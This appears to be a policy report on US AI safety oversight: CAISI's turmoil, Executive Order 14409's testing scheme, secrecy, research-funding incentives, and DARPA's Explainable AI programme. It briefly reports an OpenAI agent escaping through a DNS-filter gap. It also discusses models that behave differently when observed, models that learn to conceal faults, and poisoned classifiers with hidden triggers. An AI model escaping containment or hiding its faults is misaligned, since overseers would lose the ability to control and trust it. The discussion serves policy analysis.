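The US testing centre CAISI is part of NIST, the federal standards agency within the Commerce Department. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre's technical staff are widely regarded as some of the strongest in Washington, and Paul Christiano was its head of AI safety in July 2026.

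In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the center's director and dropped him almost at once. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the government hired and then fired him within days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in four days after he started, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites officials who said Burns was still completing his entry paperwork when the department chose someone else.

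Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in the first Trump administration, resigned as head on 20 July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk, and still held both jobs in November.

Meanwhile, other officials were trying to take over part of the centre's work. In May the national cyber director, who advises the president on computer security, proposed a new testing centre under the director of national intelligence. The same week, CAISI took down a web page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the page was removed because it was a sensitive matter for the White House. The Post's sources described a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department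 and the president's national security aides.

In June, White House officials told CAISSI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising The Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while the government carried out a new executive order. The officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISSI's staff could still test models and share results within the government. The halt was deliberate, but nobody announced an end date, and the centre had still not resumed publication five months later.

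CAISSI's test results seem to have had little influence on the June order that cut off foreign nationals. Its staff apparently tested Anthropic's new model a few days before the order, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the order mainly to a contest between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders who had influence with the president. The testers finished in time, so if Transformer is right, the problem was that the decision-makers were listening to others, not that testing was slow.

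Vacant posts and unpublished reports slowed only safety work. None of this turmoil delayed a training run, because no company needs CAISI's permission to train a model and nobody has a legal duty to follow its advice.

House rules also limit how much money a bill can authorise for CAISSI, while private developers' training budgets have no such limit. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to ABC News. Transformer puts CAISSI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and says UK AISI gets almost six times that. Both comparisons put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million. Some members of Congress tried to give CAISSI more in June, but a bill can't authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, so the bill now offers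 the maximum of $20 million.

By November, a White House office had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared that political appointees would soften findings that embarrassed the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but the reports are unpublished, so it would be hard to tell.

Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. When CAISSI was part of a standards agency, at a distance from the White House, its findings on Anthropic's model had little effect. If it reported directly to the decision-makers, its warnings would reach them sooner because they would not have to go through the head of NIST and the commerce secretary. The president was also taking more interest in the subject. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director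 of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

But the arrangement is informal, so it lasts only as long as the officials involved want it to. A new adviser could ignore CAISSI's calls, and the centre would have no document to cite. The House bill would give the centre more protection by fixing its duties in law, and would also add the money.

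### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its provisions on testing set up a four-step procedure (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold | The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA), after consulting others |
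| Label | A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting others |
| Access | The developer lets the government use the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners | The developer, since taking part is voluntary |
| Trusted partners | Selected organisations get early access, mainly to protect critical infrastructure | The developer and the government together |

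The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. The order gives CAISSI no role by name, but the agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the benchmarks and the framework. The people the NSA director must consult when deciding whether a model is covered include the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but nobody from the Commerce Department. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. Transformer heard in July that CAISSI would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, so its staff may do much of the work without having a vote.

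The 30-day period the order gives the government before a model's release was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. The order rules out any compulsory licence or advance permission, so a developer can release the model when the period ends unless somebody stops it by other means. Each day a warning spends moving between agencies therefore leaves less time to act on it but does not delay the release, as it would if developers had to wait for a decision.

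The government may have more control in practice than the order gives it. It took two of Anthropic's models offline in June under export law, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system. But holding back a release mostly affects customers. The developer can keep using the finished model in its own laboratory, including for research on the next one, so a slow review would slow capability work much less than it would have to for Wentworth's argument about centralisation to hold.

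Under the order, the NSA also helps design the tests and set the threshold, and its director then decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that nobody outside has the job of catching errors. A threshold that is too high would let dangerous models through without review, and one that is too low would overload a small group of testers with harmless models. Either mistake could go uncorrected for a long time if only the people who made it can see it.

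The federation wants research centres that already work for the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests independently. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI companies. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. The centres would help mainly by checking the tests, which they could do before a model arrives. If they also had to examine every model, their review would take up part of the 30 days.

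The order also doesn't define a covered frontier model, provides no new money, and lets developers decline to take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because the order deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, a model that deceived its users or could help someone make a pathogen might never reach a threshold based on hacking.

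### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline and classified its benchmarks and thresholds. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework itself was unclassified but had not been published. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

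On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to get the document. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that officials could use secret rules to favour some companies and punish others. The government quickly handed over 132 pages but had blacked out nearly all of the substance, as Marcus reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

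The White House had not released the framework when CBS News (2026) checked on 10 September or when Conner wrote on 13 October, and it appears not to have done so since. Conner writes that outsiders still cannot tell, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to UK AISI, whose access to American models was already uncertain.

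This secrecy leaves the developers better informed than independent safety researchers. At least three companies have seen a draft and can plan their releases around it. A university group that wants to test for dangers the government has missed cannot find out what the government tests for. It may spend months repeating classified work, or wrongly assume that the NSA has covered a particular danger. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a small non-profit cannot tell whether it would qualify. Because early access is meant to help protect infrastructure, a group that studies deception in AI might have no chance.

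### What the workers at Oak Ridge did not know

The Manhattan Project, the US programme to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, is the best-known example of compartmentation. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called compartmentation the heart of security in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. He wanted people to know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing more, and he believed this also made them more efficient because it kept them out of other people's work.

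Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, from ordinary uranium. Most of the workers did not know what the uranium was for. The physicist Richard Feynman described the consequences in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bomb, and saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. He asked if they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they did, and were astonished when he asked whether it would explode.

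The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and they reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and that slow neutrons split them far more easily. A much smaller amount of uranium-235 can therefore start a chain reaction when it is dissolved in water. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, even though the uranium would not go off like a bomb.

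Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium the workers could safely keep together, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain. First he needed permission to tell the plant's engineers about neutrons. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had told him to say, if the Army refused, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers were fully informed. An officer thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. The engineers then began to redesign the plant.

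Feynman was a gifted storyteller speaking thirty years after the event, so he may have embellished some details, but the physics is right. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, while a solution in water can need less than one. Los Alamos's own history, *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), lists no accidental chain reaction in the wartime plants. It does describe one at Oak Ridge in June 1958, when enriched uranium solution drained into a drum and eight workers received large doses of radiation. The danger was therefore real, but the wartime episode was a near miss. It shows how secrecy can endanger people, but it is not evidence of how often that happens.

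Production went on well enough under the same secrecy because managers could reduce the work to instructions that operators could follow without understanding the reasons for them. Young women ran the separation machines by keeping needles within a marked range, without knowing what the needles measured. According to Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who supervised the plants, the women produced more than a team of scientists did in a trial run.

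Nobody had written an equivalent instruction for safety, because writing one took knowledge from both Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. The plant's staff knew how large the containers were and where they stood, but those who moved them had no reason to ask about neutrons. Nobody at Los Alamos, where the physicists knew about slow neutrons, had seen the containers until Segrè's visit. The daily weighing of uranium would have shown if secrecy had cut production, whereas only an accident or a chance visit could reveal the missing safety rule.

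Secrecy did slow some technical work, as another example in Feynman's talk shows. He supervised young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos, and the Army had not told them what the calculations were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they worked out better methods, started working nights, and solved nine problems in three months. AI capability research also depends on people inventing better methods, so strict compartmentation could slow it a great deal. This is the best evidence from Oak Ridge and Los Alamos for expecting a secret state project to be slow.

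The slowdown would not necessarily help safety. A manager who saw that secrecy was delaying the calculations had an obvious reason to ask for an exception, and Feynman's group got one. But nobody can ask for an exception to address a safety problem until someone notices the problem. At OpenAI in September, an AI agent escaped through a gap in the DNS filtering. Predicting the escape required knowing about both the filter and what the new model could do. In a compartmented project, different people might know these two things and not be allowed to discuss them.

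### Where secrecy helps

Some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model could help an enemy attack a power grid, testers should know how foreign hackers work and which weaknesses they already use, and the NSA knows more about both than any university. The need for this knowledge became more urgent after Anthropic's Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers, as The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports. A detailed test of skill at making nerve agents could also serve as a manual if published.

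Uren accepts that intelligence agencies should help to test models but thinks they should not be in charge of testing. The NSA is not the place to look for expertise in biological and chemical weapons, and no single agency has all the skills required. The Commerce Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the national cyber director's office currently share oversight. Officials defended this arrangement to KEYT, a television station, as suitable for a technology that affects so many industries. Much of the industry would prefer to deal mainly with CAISI. Sharing oversight brings in more expertise, but it also means a finding must pass through more offices.

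Test questions most need to be secret. If a developer trains a model on them, even by accident, the model will score well without having the skill, or refuse those exact requests while answering similar ones. The results, the method and the rule for deciding what counts as dangerous can often still be public. For example, CAISSI recently helped its partner Scale AI produce DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or ill, which Scale released on 28 October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale withholds the test data but has described the method and the results.

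Those results are useful to other researchers. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the questions right, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use. Developers can check their own models for that fault without seeing the questions. DualChem came out 20 months after Scale and the centre announced their partnership, though recruiting experts to write and review the questions must account for some of that time.

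There are also good reasons to delay publication. A report that explains how to get round a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer has repaired them. Security researchers usually tell the developer first and publish later. Order 14409 takes a similar approach to ordinary software, setting up a clearinghouse, a central office that checks reports of flaws and coordinates the repairs. CAISSI could hold back each report until the developer had fixed the problem, but the halt on its reports covers harmless findings as well as dangerous ones.

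Ted Budd, a Republican senator, complained about this in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials. He accepted that the government needed the NSA's expertise, and asked that the agency work alongside CAISSI. But he wanted CAISSI's research published where possible, because open findings help later researchers and the companies that build tests. CAISSI's earlier reports had also warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Once the reports stop, a business choosing a model has to rely on other testers or on the seller.

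Secrecy can also be defended as a way to keep capability advances from spreading, but a blanket rule would probably take more away from safety researchers than from rival developers. If a state project discovered a much better way to train models and told nobody, foreign rivals would need longer to catch up, and slowing a rival can widen the safety margin as much as slowing the project itself. But companies already hide their best training methods from competitors, so classifying them would change relatively little. They are more open about safety. For example, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models describe weaknesses that UK AISI found, and other developers can check for the same ones.

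Government secrecy in 2026 did little to protect capability advances, because the government hid its tests, thresholds and reports while companies kept selling the models. Rivals can learn a good deal from a model on sale through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. By July, the administration was considering sanctions against Chinese companies it accused of doing this. If a state project kept its strongest models off the market, rivals could not distill them this way, but outside researchers could test only older models unless officials gave them access.

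## Why managers favour research they can measure

A state project would also have to choose which research to pay for. Officials would rarely understand the work as well as the researchers do, so they would judge it by visible results such as test scores, finished milestones and published papers. Legibility is how easily an outside manager can see, measure and compare what work produces. If safety research is less legible than capability work, managers who rely on these measures will give it too little money and time, even if they answer every application promptly.

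### The forester's tables

The idea comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott's account of why some large government plans fail. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to predict the income from the state's timber. One forester had assistants mark every tree in a sample plot with a nail, using a different colour for each of five sizes of tree. They then counted the nails left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated the wood in a standard tree of each size, and their tables let officials estimate the yield of a whole forest without visiting it. The tables left out anything that brought in no revenue, including the fodder and medicines villagers took from the forest and the insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile.

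Foresters then made the forests resemble the tables by clearing the undergrowth and planting a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. The first crop, which could take 80 years to mature, was so profitable that foresters around the world copied the method. Later crops grew badly. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce forests lost 20 to 30 percent of their output within two or three generations, probably because the first crop had used up soil that the old mixed forest had built.

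The tables measured timber accurately, but managing forests by them eventually reduced the amount of timber, and for most of a century the figures gave managers no reason to stop. A research manager could make the same mistake by counting papers or scores and neglecting the less visible work that later results depend on. Research also has a problem that forestry did not, because researchers notice what the manager counts and change their plans to suit.

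Scott accepts that governments need measurement for public health and poor relief, but he objects to plans that leave no room for unwritten practical knowledge. When workers protest by following every rule exactly, production can almost stop, because the written rules cover only part of the job.

### From proposal to renewal

An exploratory project can drop out at any of the several stages a research grant goes through, so even a modest disadvantage at each stage adds up. Suppose a conventional project has a 90 percent chance of getting through each of four stages and an exploratory one has a 70 percent chance. About 66 percent of the conventional projects would get through all four, compared with 24 percent of the exploratory ones.

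Some research ideas are lost before anyone reads a proposal, because applicants must state what they will produce, by when, and how anyone will know that they have succeeded. Researchers who don't yet know what there is to find have no good answer, and may propose something safer. Review panels at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, often want a great deal of preliminary evidence. As a result, many applicants submit work they have already largely developed, according to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009).

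Reviewers then score the remaining proposals. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. In it, 142 researchers scored 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease, with 15 assigned at random to each reviewer. A proposal's novelty was the share of possible pairs of its subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but reviewers marked down the most novel fifth. They didn't know who had written the proposals, so the scores did not reflect the applicants' reputations.

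Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, and the closest proposals scored about one point out of ten lower than the most distant. This result is solid because the assignment was random. If officials compared alignment proposals scored by specialists with computing proposals scored by generalists, the alignment proposals could look worse for that reason alone. The finding on novelty is weaker because nobody can assign novelty at random. It comes from 689 pairs of reviewers and proposals, and although the analysis controlled for factors such as the applicants' publications, the most novel ideas may have been less promising on average. Novel work may also wait longer for a verdict. *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (Information Matters, 2022), which draws on about 700,000 publications, reports that more novel papers take longer to handle.

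Funded researchers are supposed to do what they proposed. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it instead and had strong evidence that it worked within four years. The next panel's review began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

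People tell this story because the gamble succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often similar gambles fail. But it shows how exploratory work can survive when funders disapprove of it, because nobody stopped Capecchi from spending the money on it anyway. Officials in a state AI project could record what every chip was running, so an interpretability team would find it much harder to use its allotment on an experiment the officials had advised against.

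### What happens when funders tolerate failure

At renewal, the funder decides whether the results justify more money. The standard NIH grant funds a defined project, typically for three years, and reviewers are strict at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds people instead of projects, typically for five years. Its first review is lenient, researchers can change direction, and anyone it drops receives two more years of funding.

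Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who depended on other funders, especially the NIH. They weighted the prize winners so that the two groups were similar before the appointments. By their preferred estimate, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by about 97 percent. The Hughes scientists also published about 35 percent more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had written before. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

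Some of the gain may have come from the institute's skill in choosing people, and some from its money. The Hughes scientists had large budgets and published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. The institute also relies on eminent reviewers who give detailed advice, and an agency that funded thousands of people could not easily find enough such reviewers.

The two groups' output stayed close for about three years, and the gains from the more generous scheme appeared only after four or five. An official comparing the groups at the end of a standard grant would have seen no reason to prefer that scheme. AI Forge projects last only 12 months, so an official would have even less evidence to judge them by.

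But five-year grants are a poor remedy if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI could replace human AI researchers in 2027. In that case, the more useful part of the Hughes scheme is the freedom to abandon a failing idea and start another without asking permission. This freedom would also remove some of the repeated approvals that delay interpretability experiments.

A manager who waits for published results can still misjudge them. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked citations to 661,643 papers from 2001, in every field, for 15 years. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and highly novel if it ranked in the top 1 percent of its field on this measure. By the end of the period, highly novel papers had 57 percent higher odds of being among the most-cited 1 percent than comparable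 papers with no new combinations.

In their first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they moved ahead only in the fourth. They also appeared in less prestigious journals than their later citations would suggest, and those citations came mainly from other fields. A manager who counted citations after two years, or asked only specialists in the same field, would have undervalued them. But highly novel papers were also more likely to end up among the least cited, so a funder who backed them all would have paid for many failures.

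In AI the delay is probably shorter, because researchers post their work online and others build on it within weeks. The measure would also miss much alignment research, which appears on forums and company websites instead of in journals.

These studies show that ordinary funding procedures can work against exploratory research, but none of them looked at AI or compared safety research with any other kind. Whether that harms the safety margin depends on the extent to which safety work is more exploratory than capability work.

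### Which AI work a manager can measure

| Work | What a manager can see | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A larger training run | Chips in use, the loss (a number for how badly the model predicts its data), then benchmark scores | Throughout the run |
| A new training method | The loss of small models trained with and without it | Days or weeks |
| A test for dangerous skills | The share of tasks the model completes | At the end of the test |
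| A safeguard against misuse | The share of attacks it blocks, and of harmless requests it blocks by mistake | At the end of the test |
| Early interpretability research | Examples, and explanations that may or may not hold for other models | Often unclear |
| Conceptual alignment research | Definitions and arguments | No agreed point |

Large training runs suit a manager especially well. Engineers can plot the loss of several small models against the amount of computation used to train each one, then extend the curve to a larger model to tell an official roughly what loss a bigger budget will buy. The curve doesn't show which new skills the model will have.

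Some safety work is easier to measure than other safety work. Tests for dangerous skills produce scores, and so do tests of safeguards such as Anthropic's new classifier. Officials would have little trouble defending such work at a budget hearing. But an interpretability researcher who finds a pattern of activity that accompanies lying can't say what fraction of the model it explains, because nobody has a full list of what there is to find. Conceptual researchers may spend a year asking what it would mean for a model to accept correction willingly, and conclude that the question was badly put. That can be progress, but a manager looking at a chart of results couldn't distinguish it from a wasted year.

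Some of this work becomes measurable later. Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model, then score an interpretability method by how often it lets another team find the goal. But someone has to develop the method first, and that is when a patient funder matters most.

Managers who favour measurable work would therefore change the mix of safety research as well as the total. In the earlier example, capability work takes four years and safety work five. Suppose that three of those five years go to testing and safeguards, and the other two to exploratory research that builds on them. If managers fully staff the first part but halve the team for the second, the second part takes four years instead of two, safety work finishes in year 7, and the margin falls from −1 year to −3. Every chart would still show the safety programme on schedule until year 3, one year before the dangerous capability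 arrives.

### Problems that leaders cannot see

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) uses "legible" in a different sense, and argues that some safety work can do harm. For Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, a safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem remains open, but they may release one with an illegible problem because they don't know the problem is there.

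Suppose a system has two safety problems. Researchers will solve the first in year 5 and the second in year 6, but leaders can see only the first. They release the system in year 5, leaving the world unprotected against the second problem for a year. If extra researchers solve the visible problem by year 4, leaders release the system then, and the unprotected period doubles. Dai argues that progress on visible safety problems brings the danger closer, whereas in the simple model of the safety margin, safety work didn't affect when the capability arrived.

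Dai concludes that researchers should concentrate on making hidden problems visible, which would be "almost as good as solving" them. One clearly visible problem is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. Hidden problems are harder to illustrate, since a reader who doesn't already see the problem may dismiss the example. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists several hidden problems, including the risk that AI systems' great ability to coordinate will concentrate wealth and power, and the need for AI to be competent at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. Dai doubts that any amount of effort would make all of them clear to the people who matter.

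In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic judgment must lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Those three subjects are easier to train for because a computer can mark many of the answers.

Several readers doubted that leaders would hold back a system even if they could see a problem with it. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to force a release even if everyone could see a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Dai answered that the argument still works if restricted to problems that would actually hold up a release.

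OpenAI's September halt gives this answer some support. Anyone could understand why a model's escape onto the internet was a problem. Training restarted soon after engineers closed the gap, and nobody had to rule out less visible problems first.

A different reply was that visible problems are often the ones researchers can do most about. On this view, the best time for safety work is just before AI systems become dangerous, when experiments can show what is wrong. Some of that work would not speed up a release. If Anthropic had a worse written description of how its models should behave, it would probably release them just as soon, and they would be less safe. This is a strong reply because Dai's argument applies only to problems that delay a release. Dai also mentions Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve visible problems in current models to gain the skills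 to solve hidden ones.

One reader thought the greater danger was that work on visible problems makes hidden ones worse. The reader's main example was training on people's judgments. A model that learns to give answers people like may also learn to conceal its faults.

Managers have good reason to ask for measurements, since an office that funded every obscure proposal would waste most of its money. A reader who was giving up income to work on obscure problems asked how outsiders who can't understand a problem can tell useful work from wasted time. Another warned that Dai's advice might draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems into fruitless speculation.

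Under state control, the same government might both choose the research and decide when to release a model. A problem its officials could not see would then receive no money and would not delay a release. At present, charities and universities can pay for work on problems that every AI company ignores, and they could still do so if the government left outside research alone.

### Exploratory work on capabilities

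Research into new ways of building more capable models is exploratory too. Nobody knows whether a new design will work until someone tries it, and a review panel might give it a low score just as it would an unusual safety proposal. A state project that neglected such ideas could slow AI progress a good deal, as secrecy slowed the calculations at Los Alamos.

An engineer with a new training method can usually get a clear result from the first experiment by training one small model with the method and one without, then comparing their losses. A large improvement will persuade even a manager who doesn't understand the method. An alignment researcher with a new theory of how models come to deceive their users often has no such test. AI agents widen this difference in how easily the two can show results, because agents do best on tasks that end in a score.

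Capability work could also continue if managers funded no new ideas, because engineers could still train larger models for longer using existing methods. If the dangerous capability needed a new idea, the managers' caution would delay it, and the safety margin might even improve. That is less likely if the capability is only a year or two away.

### Companies and independent-minded officials

Companies also prefer research they can measure. Scott thinks large firms simplify the world as much as governments do, except that for firms "simplification must pay". Managers can more easily justify a safeguard that lets their company sell a model than a study of deception that may never affect a product. *The field factor*, a paper on industry's part in scientific publishing, hypothesises that greater industry involvement discourages papers that combine very distant areas of knowledge, partly because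 companies steer research and keep secrets. A government has no product to sell, so it could pay for safety research that benefits everyone but earns nobody a profit.

A company can change its incentives fairly easily. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study of corporate laboratories in which those whose heads had more long-term pay produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term rewards made no difference. A public agency has less freedom, they explain, because it has to spread its money across many institutions and finds an impersonal choice between projects easier to defend to Congress than a bet on one scientist.

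A merger of the companies would also leave fewer people who could approve an unusual safety idea. Suppose five companies each have an independent 20 percent chance of backing such an idea. The chance that at least one backs it is about 67 percent. If a single project replaced all five and was no more likely to back the idea than each of them had been, the chance would fall to 20 percent. The real loss would be smaller, because the companies' managers read the same papers and often share the same doubts.

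Some public funders avoid much of this by trusting individual officials. ARIA could cancel its £18 million competition so quickly because only a few people had to agree. UK AISI's Alignment Project paid for work in economics and cognitive science that a panel looking for benchmark scores might have rejected. DARPA is famous for giving its programme managers freedom, though those managers also set numerical targets, as in its programmes on explainable AI and deceptive inputs.

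An official with this freedom can fund a project whose promise is hard to prove, but the protection may not last. DARPA's programme managers usually leave within about five years. A successor must then decide whether to renew the project, often with little evidence except the results so far.

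## DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA runs fixed-term programmes, each under a manager with wide powers to choose the problem, the teams and the targets. Universities and companies do the research under contract.

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme is a completed example of government funding for research close to interpretability. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the programme's managers and chief evaluator, dates the idea to 2015. DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and planning, then invited proposals in August 2016. Research began in May 2017, about two years after the idea and nine months after the call for proposals, and ended in 2021.

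AI changed a great deal during the programme. DARPA planned it around systems like the most impressive ones of 2015, which recognised objects in photographs or played video games. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, the language models from which today's frontier models descend. By then the teams were already working on questions about images, the strategy game StarCraft and simulated drones.

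### Explanations for users

DARPA's web page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the goal as helping people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA was thinking of users more than researchers. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, gives the example of an intelligence analyst whose software flags activity in a mass of data, and who must decide whether to report it. Another example is an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and needs to know when it will fail. Appropriate trust includes distrust, since a good explanation should lead the user to overrule the system when it is wrong.

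Eleven teams each had to build a more explainable model and an interface to present its explanations. Some altered neural networks so that people could name the networks' internal features. Others used simpler models whose reasoning people could follow, and others probed a trained network from outside and built a simpler model to imitate it. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

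DARPA planned to judge explanations mainly by their effect on the user.

| Measure | What the testers wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does the user find the explanation clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Can the user predict what the system will do, and where it is weak? |
| Task performance | Does the user make better decisions? |
| Trust | Does the user know when to rely on the system and when not to? |
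| Correction (for extra credit) | Can the user find and fix the system's errors? |

To isolate that effect, the teams would compare people who saw full explanations with people who saw partial ones or none, and with people using an ordinary system that offered no explanations.

These are sensible tests for an analyst's software but weaker tests of alignment. Someone who learns to predict a system during an experiment has learned how it behaves in similar situations. If a model behaved well under observation and differently elsewhere, its users could do well on every measure and still be wrong about it.

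### What the user studies found

The programme ran three rounds of evaluation, and its user studies had about 12,700 participants in all. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments. The rest worked alone, many through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

Every study of how people use an AI system needed approval from an ethics board at the researchers' institution and then from a Pentagon office, which also checked the board's findings. A team that only trains a model on existing data needs neither approval. Still, the teams recruited thousands of people, so the reviews cannot have severely hindered their work.

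Turek, the second programme manager, summarised the results in a set of slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that did not. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. Users' trust rose significantly more when they could also give the system advice. In driving experiments at Berkeley, advice in the form of written rules made a self-driving system safer and more trusted.

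A manager who measured only satisfaction would have overrated many of these explanations, because people liked them even when they were no help.

One study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested radiologists on a system for detecting collapsed lungs. The system explained each decision by showing similar images from its training data. The radiologists predicted the system's answers more accurately than they diagnosed the condition, which suggests that they had learned something about the system itself from the examples.

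The result closest to safety work concerned poisoned classifiers, which are image-recognition models in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes mistakes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that a person using an XAI tool identified these models better than the automated detectors of September 2020 did alone. They also found that the exact trigger wasn't needed to cause mistakes, so people other than the original attacker could exploit the weakness.

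### An agent with little to explain

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), a team from Charles River Analytics and two universities, are unusually frank about what went wrong in their own work in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game where the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played well and seemed to dodge enemies on purpose. The researchers wanted their software to explain the agent's moves, for example by reporting that it had turned west because of an enemy and would otherwise have gone straight on. The software never produced sensible explanations, and they spent a long time looking for bugs in it.

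The fault was in the agent, whose score collapsed when the researchers removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general rule for the others. The researchers had set out to explain a capable agent, and their discovery that it was much less capable than its ordinary scores suggested is a useful safety finding.

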